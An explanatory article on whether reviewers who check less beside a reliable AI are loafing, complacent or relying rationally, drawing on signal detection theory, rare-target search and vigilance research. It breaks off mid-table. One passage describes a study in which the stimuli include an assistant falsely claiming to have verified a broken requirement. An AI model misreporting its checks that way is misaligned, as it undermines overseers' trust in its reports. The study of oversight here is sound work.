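# Loafing or rational reliance: why people check less beside a reliable AI

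## When does checking less count as a lapse?

Many jobs now include reviewing what an AI has already handled. A radiologist reads a scan after software has searched it for tumours, and an engineer approves code that an AI assistant wrote. When the AI is usually right, people tend to check less thoroughly than they would without it, and researchers disagree about whether that is a failing. The disagreement is older than today's AI, and much of the research comes from cockpits and control rooms, where checking less is usually called "complacency".

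The *checker* is the person who reviews the work. In one common arrangement, an AI inspects work that people have done and the checker inspects it again, as with the scan. In the other, the AI does the work and the checker reviews it, as with the code. In both cases, a *residual error* is an error that remains when the AI has finished, so only the checker can catch it.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 expense claims a month, and employees make a mistake on 50 of the forms. The office could buy software that inspects the forms before a clerk does the final check. If the software corrects 45 of the 50 and leaves the correct forms unchanged, 5 mistakes remain for the clerk to find. The office could instead buy software that fills in the forms itself from photographs of receipts. If it gets 995 of them right, 5 mistakes again remain.

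The *base rate* is the share of items that contain an error before the checker looks. Here it is 5% with no software and 0.5% with either product. *Reliability* is how often the AI is right, and the figure means little unless we know which cases it covers. The inspecting software judges 99.5% of all forms correctly but catches only 90% of the faulty ones.

Now suppose the clerk reports 4 of the 5 remaining mistakes. Her *hit rate* is 80%, and the fifth mistake is a *miss*. If she also objects to 10 of the 995 sound forms, those objections are *false alarms*, and her false alarm rate is about 1%. Neither rate looks bad, yet 10 of her 14 objections are wrong, which is hard to avoid when so few forms contain mistakes. Her hit rate depends on whether she opens the forms at all, how well she tells faulty forms from sound ones, and how much evidence she wants before she objects.

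### Four ways to say "too little"

Suppose the clerk spent two minutes on each form before she had the software and now spends thirty seconds. Whether this is a lapse depends on what we compare the thirty seconds with.

The most direct comparison is with her own two minutes. Psychologists who study groups compare people in this way. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993), a review of the experiments, defines social loafing as the drop in motivation and effort when people work collectively rather than individually or "coactively" (side by side, without pooling the results). The review covers groups of people, so applying the idea to a person and an AI is a bit of a stretch, but researchers can easily measure her checking alone and beside the AI and take the difference.

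A sensible clerk would fail this test too. If a two-minute check finds any mistake in a form, then without the software she finds one mistake in every 20 forms, or one for every 40 minutes of checking. With the software she finds one in every 200 forms, or one for every 400 minutes, which is most of a working day. Few offices would want her to keep checking as much as before. The subtraction gives the same answer whether a clerk cuts back because there is less to find or because she is lazy and something else is supposedly taking care of it.

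Checking less is *loafing* only when people put less effort into a shared task than it warrants because someone or something else is also doing it. It is *rational reliance* when they check only as much as the AI's error rate, the stakes, and the time and effort checking takes justify. An experiment that only compares people working alone with people working beside an AI can show that effort fell, but not that it fell too far.

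Research on automation instead compares how much people check with an optimal amount. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on people who supervise automated systems. Drawing on that review, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define *complacency* in three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some optimal or normative rate, and performance fails as a result. By this definition, the clerk is complacent only if the right amount of checking was more than thirty seconds. This improves on the loafing comparison, but somebody has to work out the right amount.

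Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. But they also pointed out, as Merritt and colleagues note, that shifting attention to the manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. If the shift is rational, the monitoring isn't below the optimum, so it isn't complacency under the three-part definition.

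Everyday usage often leaves out the optimum. *Designing for Doubt* (UXmatters, 2026), an article for people who design AI workflows, uses "complacency" to mean verifying less because one believes the system doesn't require it. If the belief is true, that is a fair description of rational reliance. The article's example is a person who accepts a security fix because the AI has a 99%-correct record, and who doesn't notice that the fix also creates a performance bottleneck. One can't tell from this whether accepting the fix was a mistake, because that depends on how bad the bottleneck is, how long a proper review would have taken, and what the 99% refers to. If it covers only whether the fixes close the security hole, the person relied on a number that doesn't measure how reliably the AI avoids side effects.

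In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) were concerned with belief rather than effort. They wanted trust to be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches what the system can actually do, and they called trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust". If software leaves about 5 mistakes in 1,000 forms, a clerk who believes this is calibrated, while one who thinks it leaves none is overtrusting it. Identifying overtrust is useful because better information can correct a false belief about the error rate. But a correct belief doesn't settle how much to check. A checker may know that the residual error rate is 0.5%, which may be tolerable for lunch receipts but require a full recheck for chemotherapy doses. Trust also doesn't fully determine effort. Merritt and colleagues observe that workload may pull attention away from a system even when the operator's trust in it is low.

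Checking less is also a lapse when it breaks a rule. If the office has told the clerk to open every receipt and she doesn't, she has failed to do a required check, whatever the software's error rate. *Complacency*, a review of the term by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, mentions flight data that showed low compliance with pre-take-off control checks among business pilots. We can call a skipped check a breach without working out how much checking is optimal, but that doesn't establish that the check was worth doing. The flight control checks surely were, since they are quick and a jammed control can kill everyone on board. Some other rules require more checking than is worthwhile, but skipping those checks is still a breach.

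### The quarrel over "complacency"

The psychologist Neville Moray thought that automation researchers had accused operators of complacency without working out how much checking would be optimal. His objection was partly moral. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted by Aerossurance, wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie with poor system design. The other part of his objection, which Moray (2003) took further, concerns what we can infer from a missed signal.

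Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all at once. The best they can do is divide their looks according to how often each thing goes wrong and how much harm a late discovery would do. A system that almost never fails needs few looks. Sooner or later it will fail between looks, and even an ideal monitor will miss the failure, so a missed failure doesn't prove that someone monitored too little. Proving that requires comparing the number of looks with the ideal number. Moray called monitoring at about the right rate *eutactic*, looking too rarely complacency, and looking too often scepticism.

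A small model gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Say an operator has other work to do, and each look at the automated system costs one point of that work. A fault costs two points for every minute that it goes unnoticed. Faults come at random, on average once every M minutes, and the operator looks every T minutes. A fault then waits about T/2 minutes before the operator sees it, so the running cost per minute is approximately

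1/T + (1/M) × 2 × (T/2) = 1/T + T/M

As T grows, looks add less to the total and unnoticed faults add more. The total is lowest at T = √M. Suppose an experimenter scores every fault as a miss unless the operator notices it within five minutes.

| Average time between faults | Best interval between looks | Share of faults the ideal operator notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 5 minutes | all |
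| 100 minutes | 10 minutes | half |
| 400 minutes | 20 minutes | a quarter |

The operator in the bottom row misses three faults out of four and is doing everything right.

This changes how some of the standard findings should be read. Merritt and colleagues report that May and others (1993) varied the reliability of the automation and found that people detected more failures when reliability was lower. Ideal operators would do the same, as the table shows. Even with unreliable automation, people in that research detected fewer errors than when they worked manually. Ideal operators would also look less often in this case, because automation that works only some of the time still removes some of the faults a manual operator would face. A count of misses doesn't show how much less often people should have looked.

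Another result from 1993 fits Moray's picture rather well. Parasuraman and colleagues found that complacency varied with the automation's reliability when operators had several tasks, and that reliability made no difference when they had only the one. In the model, an operator with nothing else to do pays nothing for a look, so the best policy is to watch constantly however reliable the system is. (A defender of the term can reply that this is also just what limited attention would produce, and the result doesn't choose between them.)

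Even people who keep the word "complacency" accept some of Moray's criticism. Merritt and colleagues call it "somewhat circular" to infer complacency only when an error has occurred, since the error is then part of the definition. They point to an alternative from Bahner and others (2008), who compare the operator's monitoring rate with an optimal one. On this view, Moray found a flaw in one way of measuring complacency, but the concept is still usable.

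Defenders can also point to better evidence than missed errors. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked operators' eyes and found that those who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. If everyone in an experiment faces the same screen and payoffs, there is presumably one best rate of looking, so operators who look at different rates can't all be checking optimally. This doesn't show which of them were wrong, though, because those who caught the errors may have been looking too much.

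In 1997, two groups of researchers moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, but according to Merritt and colleagues, this did not eliminate complacency. One failed redesign doesn't show that designers are never to blame, but it does suggest that the problem lay in where operators directed their attention, not only in where they looked.

The defence is weakest when researchers try to measure complacency. Merritt and colleagues wanted a questionnaire to identify people prone to it. They gave 475 online respondents hypothetical scenarios with heavy workloads and varying levels of risk, asked how often they would monitor the automation, and counted less monitoring as more complacency. A respondent who correctly judged that a low-risk system needed little monitoring would have scored as complacent. The part of the questionnaire about attitudes to monitoring did predict the answers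 (a correlation of −0.42), but the answers measured how much people said they would monitor. They didn't show whether that was too little, which was supposed to be the central question under the definition.

Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarises, proposed dropping the label "complacency" and asking instead whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, how much of it they were prepared to accept. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach in a report on track workers. In one of the report's cases, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its worksite without incident while trains were still running. After lunch they assumed that it would be fine to do so again, and had a near miss. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. In Innes-Jones's more specific terms, they misjudged the risk, since one uneventful walk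 is almost no evidence about how dangerous the walk is. A clerk who has opened several thousand forms and found nearly all of them correct has much better grounds to relax, a difference that is lost if both the clerk and the team are called complacent.

### Comparing operators with an optimal schedule

If the argument depends on the optimum, someone needs to compute it. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did this for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks while automation ran one of them. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and worked out the best schedule for when to look at each one. Then they applied the model to data from earlier experiments to see how large a penalty the participants' monitoring had incurred.

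Bagheri and Jamieson's results don't fully support either side. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at greater cost, so by this benchmark they weren't monitoring ideally and just getting unlucky. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for the poor performance. Complacency should increase as uneventful minutes pass and trust grows, whereas improvement looks more like learning a schedule. This is one reanalysis of existing data, and a high total cost doesn't show whether people looked too rarely or just at the wrong moments. Still, it is the kind of comparison that Moray's argument calls for, and most accusations of complacency don't include one.

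Surprisingly, their optimal schedule also stays the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the small model above the best interval gets longer as faults get rarer. The results can differ because the optimum depends on how a delay in noticing a fault affects the harm it does. In the small model, damage builds up minute by minute. Suppose instead that a fault does no damage if the operator notices it within five minutes and full damage otherwise. Looking more often than every five minutes then has no benefit. Looking less often reduces the number of looks and the number of faults caught in time by the same proportion, so if looking every five minutes is worthwhile, looking less often is worse. The best interval therefore stays at five minutes until faults become so rare that the operator should stop looking entirely.

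An operator who checks less when automation is more reliable may be adjusting correctly under minute-by-minute costs, but is making a mistake over a wide range of reliability under deadline costs.

### What a verdict has to state

Anyone who calls the clerk's thirty seconds too little needs a benchmark for how long she should have spent. That depends on how many errors remain, how much harm an error does if it is missed or caught late, and how much time and effort checking takes. The AI's reliability is only one of the inputs. Being easy to count doesn't make "verify everything" the right benchmark, because full verification is the right amount only when preventing the errors is worth more than the time it takes.

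They also have to say whose costs and benefits the benchmark includes. Suppose a full check takes two minutes of the clerk's time, which costs the office £1, and an average mistake costs the office £100. If each form has a 0.5% chance of a mistake, a full check prevents an average loss of 50p, so the office would lose money by insisting on it. But some mistakes also cost employees money. If the average mistake costs them a further £300, the same check prevents an average of £2 in combined losses and is worth doing. The clerk may reach a different answer for herself, since she does the tedious part and might never hear about the mistakes she let through.

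## Do checkers notice less, or want more evidence before they object?

When the clerk passes a faulty form, she may have seen nothing odd about it, or she may have noticed a strange total but let it go because she assumed the software would have caught a real mistake. Her hit rate falls either way. To tell the two apart, we also need her false alarms, and signal detection theory is the standard way to combine them with hits. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who wrote in 1860 about why people comparing two small weights sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. Fechner proposed that the sensation varies randomly from one lift to the next, so the person is reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

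### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory reduces everything the clerk notices about a form to one quantity, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong with it. A smudged receipt adds a little, and a total that doesn't match adds a lot. Faulty forms produce more evidence than sound ones on average, but both vary enough that some sound forms look worse than some faulty ones. The clerk has to choose a cut-off and object to any form with evidence above it. With a lower cut-off, the clerk catches more mistakes but also objects to more sound forms, which annoys colleagues who did nothing wrong.

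In the simplest version, the evidence from sound forms and the evidence from faulty forms follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for faulty forms further to the right. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between them. A higher c means the clerk wants more evidence and objects less often.

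Nobody can observe these curves directly, but we can work out both numbers from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. We need the function z, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the cut-off k standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve. The false alarm rate is the area of that curve beyond k, so z(F) = −k. The faulty curve's centre is d′ further along, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

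d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint is at d′/2, so c is k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Simple accuracy doesn't separate the two numbers. Wixted imagines two people in a memory test who have to say which faces they have seen before. One says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The other says yes to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second only 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0, and the second is more willing to say yes. Accuracy is even less useful for judging someone who works beside a reliable AI. If 5 forms in 1,000 contain a mistake, a clerk who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time.

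### One hit rate, three explanations

Suppose a checker working alone reports 85% of faulty items and objects to 10% of sound ones. When she works beside an AI, she reports only 66% of faulty items. (The 85% and 66% resemble the rates in an experiment on circuit-board inspection, and the 10% is invented.) To tell whether she notices less or wants more evidence before she objects, we also need to know how often she objects to sound items when she works beside the AI.

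| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Beside the AI, if false alarms fall | 0.66 | 0.028 | 2.32 | 0.75 |
| Beside the AI, if false alarms stay the same | 0.66 | 0.10 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Beside the AI, if false alarms rise | 0.66 | 0.255 | 1.07 | 0.12 |

If her false alarm rate fell to about 3%, she can still tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before, but she wants more evidence before she objects. If it rose to about 26%, her standard of evidence is the same, but she has become much worse at telling the items apart. If it stayed at 10%, both her standard of evidence and her ability to tell the items apart have changed. The criterion, c, can change while the false alarm rate stays the same because c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves come closer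 together.

An experiment that reports only how many errors people caught is therefore consistent with all three explanations. Research on long periods of watching has the same problem. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) complain that the field relies on detection rates, which both sensitivity and criterion can affect. They add that many of the field's common tasks produce too few false alarms to separate the two.

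A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity doesn't tell us whether a clerk is being sensible or lazy. Objecting to a form means writing to a colleague and perhaps having an argument, so a lazy clerk has a good reason to demand more evidence before she objects. A sensible clerk who cuts her check from two minutes to thirty seconds will gather less evidence, so her sensitivity (d′) will fall. The right criterion depends on how rare the remaining errors are and how much harm each kind of wrong decision does.

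The comparison also has to use the same errors in both conditions. If the AI removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, the checker's d′ will fall even if she works exactly as before.

### Forms that nobody opened

The formulas assume that the checker looks at every item. Suppose instead that she approves 30% of the forms without opening them and treats the rest just as she did when she worked alone. On the forms she opens, she still has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. She can't object to a form she hasn't opened, so over the whole pile her rates are

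H = 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and F = 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07

These give a d′ of 1.72 and a c of 0.62. She appears both to notice less and to want more evidence, but she did neither on the forms she looked at. Skipping about 22% of the forms would be enough to lower her hit rate to the 0.66 in the earlier example.

In 1963, soon after researchers began using signal detection to study watchkeeping, Jerison and Pickett suggested that people might be deciding whether to attend to the display at all, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of that research by Klein and Feltmate (2025). A spell of inattention produces no hits and no false alarms, and Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

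Skipping reduces hits and false alarms by the same proportion, here 30%. That pattern suggests skipping but doesn't prove it, because a real change in both d′ and c can produce the same pair of rates. A better method is to record which forms the checker opened and calculate d′ and c for those alone, though she may have opened some without paying attention. Another option is to plant known errors in the work, called *seeded errors*, and measure whether she catches them. If she misses 30% of the seeded errors that anyone looking would notice, she probably isn't looking at about 30% of the items.

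### Scarce false alarms, uneven curves and long documents

A checker who never objects to a sound form is difficult to score because the function z has no finite value at zero. Researchers therefore substitute a small rate, commonly the rate that half an error would give. If someone objects to none of 100 sound forms, either alone or beside the AI, that rate is 0.5/100, or 0.005. If her hit rate again falls from 0.85 to 0.66 beside the AI, her d′ falls from 3.61 to 2.99 and her c rises from 0.77 to 1.08.

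But perhaps she only became stricter, and her true false alarm rate dropped from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,500. We could easily see no false alarms in 100 sound forms at either rate. Her d′ wouldn't have changed, and her c would have risen by 0.62, twice as much as we calculated. When false alarms are already near zero, a pure change of criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Wixted advises researchers to fix the procedure where they can, for example by testing more items, and to use the half-error correction only for the few extreme cases that remain.

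Scarce errors are as much of a problem as scarce false alarms, because they make the hit rate hard to estimate. In the office where 5 mistakes remained in 1,000 forms and the clerk caught 4, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from 28% to 99%. Planting more errors narrows the interval but also raises the base rate, and research on rare targets shows that people respond to the base rate.

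The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is also doubtful. Some mistakes are glaring and others are nearly invisible, so evidence from faulty forms probably varies more than evidence from sound ones. Suppose the sound curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the faulty curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A checker who puts her cut-off at 1.28 has a hit rate of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, and the usual formula gives a d′ of 2.43. If she moves her cut-off to 2, the rates become 0.75 and 0.023, and d′ rises to 2.67 even though she is no more perceptive. In a real experiment, such a rise could hide a loss of sensitivity.

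The remedy is to collect more than one pair of hit and false alarm rates. If checkers say how confident they are that each form is faulty, a researcher can treat each level of confidence as a cut-off, calculate the two rates it would give, and plot hits against false alarms. The resulting curve is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. If a checker's points beside the AI lie on the same curve as her points when working alone, only her criterion has moved. If they lie on a lower curve, she has become worse at telling faulty forms from sound ones. Wixted notes that the area under the curve measures how well someone discriminates without assuming that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. A researcher can also show people two forms, exactly one of which is faulty, and ask which it is. This removes the criterion, but the task is unlike any reviewer's job.

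Long documents complicate this further, because the checker has to find the error as well as suspect that there is one. Suppose an expense claim has 20 lines and at most one of them is wrong. The clerk catches a wrong line 75% of the time and wrongly suspects a sound line 1% of the time, so her d′ for single lines is 3.0. But over 20 sound lines, she has an 18% chance of suspecting at least one. If we score whole claims, her hit rate is 79% and her false alarm rate is 18%, so her d′ is only 1.7. Longer claims make her look less sensitive even if she reads each line equally well.

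Some of those hits are also accidents. In about 4% of the faulty claims, she objects to a sound line and misses the one with the error. If the mistake is in the hotel bill and she sends the claim back with a query about the taxi, the mistake may well go uncorrected. A researcher should count an objection as a hit only if it identifies the error.

### What people do when targets are rare

A reliable AI makes errors rare, and psychologists have spent two decades studying how people search for rare things, mostly with airport baggage and medical scans in mind. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial baggage and found that they did much worse when the targets were rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect ("prevalence" means the base rate). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues,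 2026) reports that, across later experiments, lowering the base rate alone can raise the share of targets that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

An early suggestion was that people missed rare targets because they pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and they then rarely missed rare targets. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) used more realistic X-ray images of luggage and found that slowing people down didn't remove the effect. The errors also suggested a change in the criterion, because false alarms fell as misses rose, while sensitivity changed little (measured by d′, it rose slightly).

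Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this more closely by having twelve observers each search 1,000 simulated bags while the base rate of targets rose and fell in a smooth wave. The observers' criterion and the time they took to declare a bag clear changed with the base rate. Their d′ and the time they took to report a target stayed about the same.

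Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity changes two separate decisions. When targets are rare, searchers want more evidence before they decide that an object in the bag is a target, and they stop looking sooner if they haven't found anything. The clerk would be stopping sooner if she read the first six lines of a claim, found them in order, and approved the other fourteen unread. She might have objected to line 15 on very little evidence if she had reached it.

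Researchers still dispute how many misses come from each decision. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they never looked at directly. It attributes most errors in rare-target searches to incomplete search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation for misses in searches where the display changes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from 2026, proposes instead that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare.

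The best summary of the numbers is a meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, who combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of a low base rate (1–30%, mostly 2–5%) with one near 50%. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two conditions divided by the variation between people. People set a stricter criterion when targets were rare, and the difference was very large by the usual standards in psychology (g = 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). There was no clear difference in sensitivity (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

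The true shift in criterion may be smaller. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely reason. They could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the others lacked the necessary data. Including the missing comparisons probably wouldn't reverse the result, but it might shrink it.

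The sensitivity result deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because an average difference in d′ near zero doesn't rule out a good deal of inattention. If people were tuning out for whole trials, calculated d′ should fall, as it did for the checker who skipped forms. But if evidence from real targets varies more than evidence from other objects, a stricter cut-off should raise calculated d′, which could cancel out the fall.

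Probably the most important finding for someone reviewing an AI's work is that the shift towards a stricter criterion was significantly larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people are usually told that they were right to report nothing, and from this they learn how rare the targets are. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect. In two of the experiments they describe, one on road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells, people without feedback didn't become reliably stricter.

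Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge items one at a time, such as faces that might be threatening, and found that as threatening faces became rarer, people began to call milder faces threatening. A reviewer who rarely finds an error and never hears about her misses might likewise start to object to trivial things. None of this research involved a reliable AI that had already checked the items, so the results show the effect of rarity alone. A person who believes the AI has already looked has a further reason to let a doubtful item go.

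### Do long watches make people less sensitive?

Reviewing also goes on for hours. In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for brief, occasional signals detect fewer of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have argued since 1963 about whether it comes from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe two experimental papers from that year with opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a much faster task, found a drop in sensitivity (d′).

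The speed of the task does not fully explain the difference, though it once seemed to. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity falls only if events arrive quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. His fast condition had 30 events a minute, while a clerk who spends thirty seconds on each form checks two a minute. But See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in many kinds of task, including some slow ones, with an average effect size of 0.71.

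Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments is an artefact. They reasoned that modern tasks are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. When observers become stricter, only their hits can visibly fall, which lowers the calculated d′.

To demonstrate it, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to targets, which were words naming four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects, which are hard to mistake for animals. For the other group, they replaced some of the objects with lures, which were animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. Lures tempt people into false alarms, so the false alarm rate was high enough to be able to fall. When they analysed all the responses together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity over time.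 When they compared only targets and lures, people still became stricter but no longer seemed to lose sensitivity.

This shows that a criterion shift can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, but not that it always is. Fraulini and colleagues criticised the argument's theory and methods in a published reply, and Klein and Feltmate add that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the earlier literature. An objection Jerison raised in the 1970s also applies to this kind of design. He pointed out that most people in vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms, and argued that an experimenter who deliberately provokes them may be removing what makes the task suitable for studying sustained attention.

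McCarley and Yamani (2021) avoided some of the trouble by varying the strength of the signals. They plotted the chance that people reported a signal against its strength, and compared the curves from early and late in the session. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, a stricter criterion moves it towards stronger signals, and lapses of attention lower its ceiling, since a person who isn't attending misses even the strongest signal. They found evidence for all three. Other researchers later applied the method to a large dataset in which the standard analysis had shown a highly significant loss of sensitivity. According to Klein and Feltmate, the new analysis found evidence for lapses instead.

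Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls, and the earlier disagreement between tasks supports them. But the finding of a stricter criterion has held up better under improved methods than the finding of lower sensitivity. Anyone who claims that reviewers "notice less" late in a shift, or beside an AI, should first rule out a false alarm rate near zero and periods when the reviewer wasn't looking.

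### Signal detection and the oversight of AI

Laws and guidelines increasingly require people to oversee AI systems in risky settings. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating this oversight as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for errors in the AI's outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect how well the overseer distinguishes errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) or how readily they report them. The paper presents a framework, not an experiment. Separating sensitivity from readiness to report is useful for choosing a remedy, because better information might help an overseer who can't see what is wrong but may do little for one who sees a problem and doesn't think it is worth raising.

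Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. This means someone has to choose a standard of fairness before an overseer's d′ can be calculated, and no measurement can settle that choice. Suppose she objects when an AI turns down a loan application. Her objection may be a hit if fairness means equal approval rates for two groups, but it may be a false alarm if fairness means applying the same income rule to everybody. Two reasonable standards can therefore give her quite different scores.

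*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on this framework and asks whether overseers can detect the relevant cues. It lists bad interfaces and too little time as obstacles, along with overseers' own lack of attention, motivation or training. In signal detection terms, all of these could lower d′. Bad interfaces and too little time are faults in the working conditions, which fits Moray's complaint that researchers blame operators for poor design.

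*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. One experiment changed what they learned before the task, and the other changed how the information appeared during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, but these comparisons don't test whether people check less because an AI has already done the work.

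*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent use of the method, but its overseers are five language models rather than people. Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. There were 19 tasks, each with a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The study varied the "procedural trace", an account of the steps by which the assistant had supposedly reached and checked its answer. This ranged from no trace to a detailed one in which, for the faulty recommendations, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

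When the reviews carried no labels to show which restaurant they described, a detailed trace made the models more likely to object. The false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, while the hit rate stayed at 99% or above. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, which means that the models needed less evidence to object. The effect was concentrated in three of the models. The other two, both Claude Opus models, barely changed.

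Chen and colleagues also checked for accidental hits, in which a model objected for the wrong reason. In 98% of hits, the model named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

The conclusion that only the criterion moved is less secure than it looks, because the hit rates were close to 100%, which creates the mirror image of the false alarm problem. Without a trace, the models missed about 4 of the 285 faulty recommendations, and with a detailed trace they missed none. The d′ of 2.66 therefore depends on the correction for a perfect score, and so partly on the number of items. About 60% of the false alarms also came with the explanation that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. That suggests a lack of usable evidence at least as much as a stricter attitude, and the explanation disappeared when the reviews were labelled. Even then, false alarms rose with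 more detailed traces in the three susceptible models, so missing labels don't fully account for the increase.

Chen and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks, so the results can't show whether human reviewers would become suspicious or complacent when reading the same accounts. The researchers suggest repeating the test with errors that are harder to find, which would also let the hit rate vary more.

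## How much more evidence should a checker want once the AI finds nothing wrong?

If the software is usually right, then its finding no errors is evidence that the form is sound, and a sensible clerk would weigh that against any strange total she notices. We can calculate exactly how much evidence she should need before flagging the form if we know how often forms are faulty, the software's error rates, and how harmful each kind of wrong decision is.

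Robinson and Sorkin proposed the standard way to adjust for the AI's verdict in a 1985 chapter, *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*. Their checker has two cut-offs for how much evidence of her own she needs before she objects to an item, a low one if the AI flagged it and a high one if the AI cleared it. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this as the most common account of how people work with an aid that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

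### The best cut-off

Suppose the clerk has looked at a form and has to decide. She should object when

P(faulty) × cost of a miss > P(sound) × cost of a false alarm

where the probabilities take account of everything she knows. Bayes' theorem separates what she knew before she looked from what she saw. Her odds that the form is faulty are the odds before she looked, multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often a faulty form would produce the evidence she saw than a sound form would. It follows that she should object when the likelihood ratio is higher than

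β = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where the probabilities are now the ones from before she looked. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the same formula and measure each cost against the value of getting that item right.

The AI's verdict changes only the first bracket. For a form the AI has cleared, the clerk should use the odds against an error among cleared forms, which are much higher than the odds among all forms. The second bracket stays the same as long as a missed mistake does the same harm whether or not the AI also missed it.

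To turn β into a criterion, we need the two bell curves again. At a point c standard deviations above the midpoint between them, the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power c × d′. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β / d′

Someone with a high d′ doesn't have to move her cut-off far, because each step along the scale of evidence tells her more.

### An AI that catches 95% of errors

Suppose that 20% of items contain an error, and that the AI flags 95% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 items, 200 are faulty. The AI flags 190 of those and clears 10. It also flags 40 of the 800 sound items and clears 760. So 10 of the 770 cleared items, or 1.3%, contain an error. The odds against an error are 4 to 1 before the AI's check and 76 to 1 once it clears the item.

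Let the checker's d′ be 2, with or without the AI. The table gives her best criterion and the rates that follow from it.

| Costs | Situation | Chance of an error | β | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No AI | 20% | 4 | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| Equal | AI flags the item | 83% | 0.21 | −0.78 | 96% | 41% |
| Equal | AI clears the item | 1.3% | 76 | 2.17 | 12% | 0.08% |
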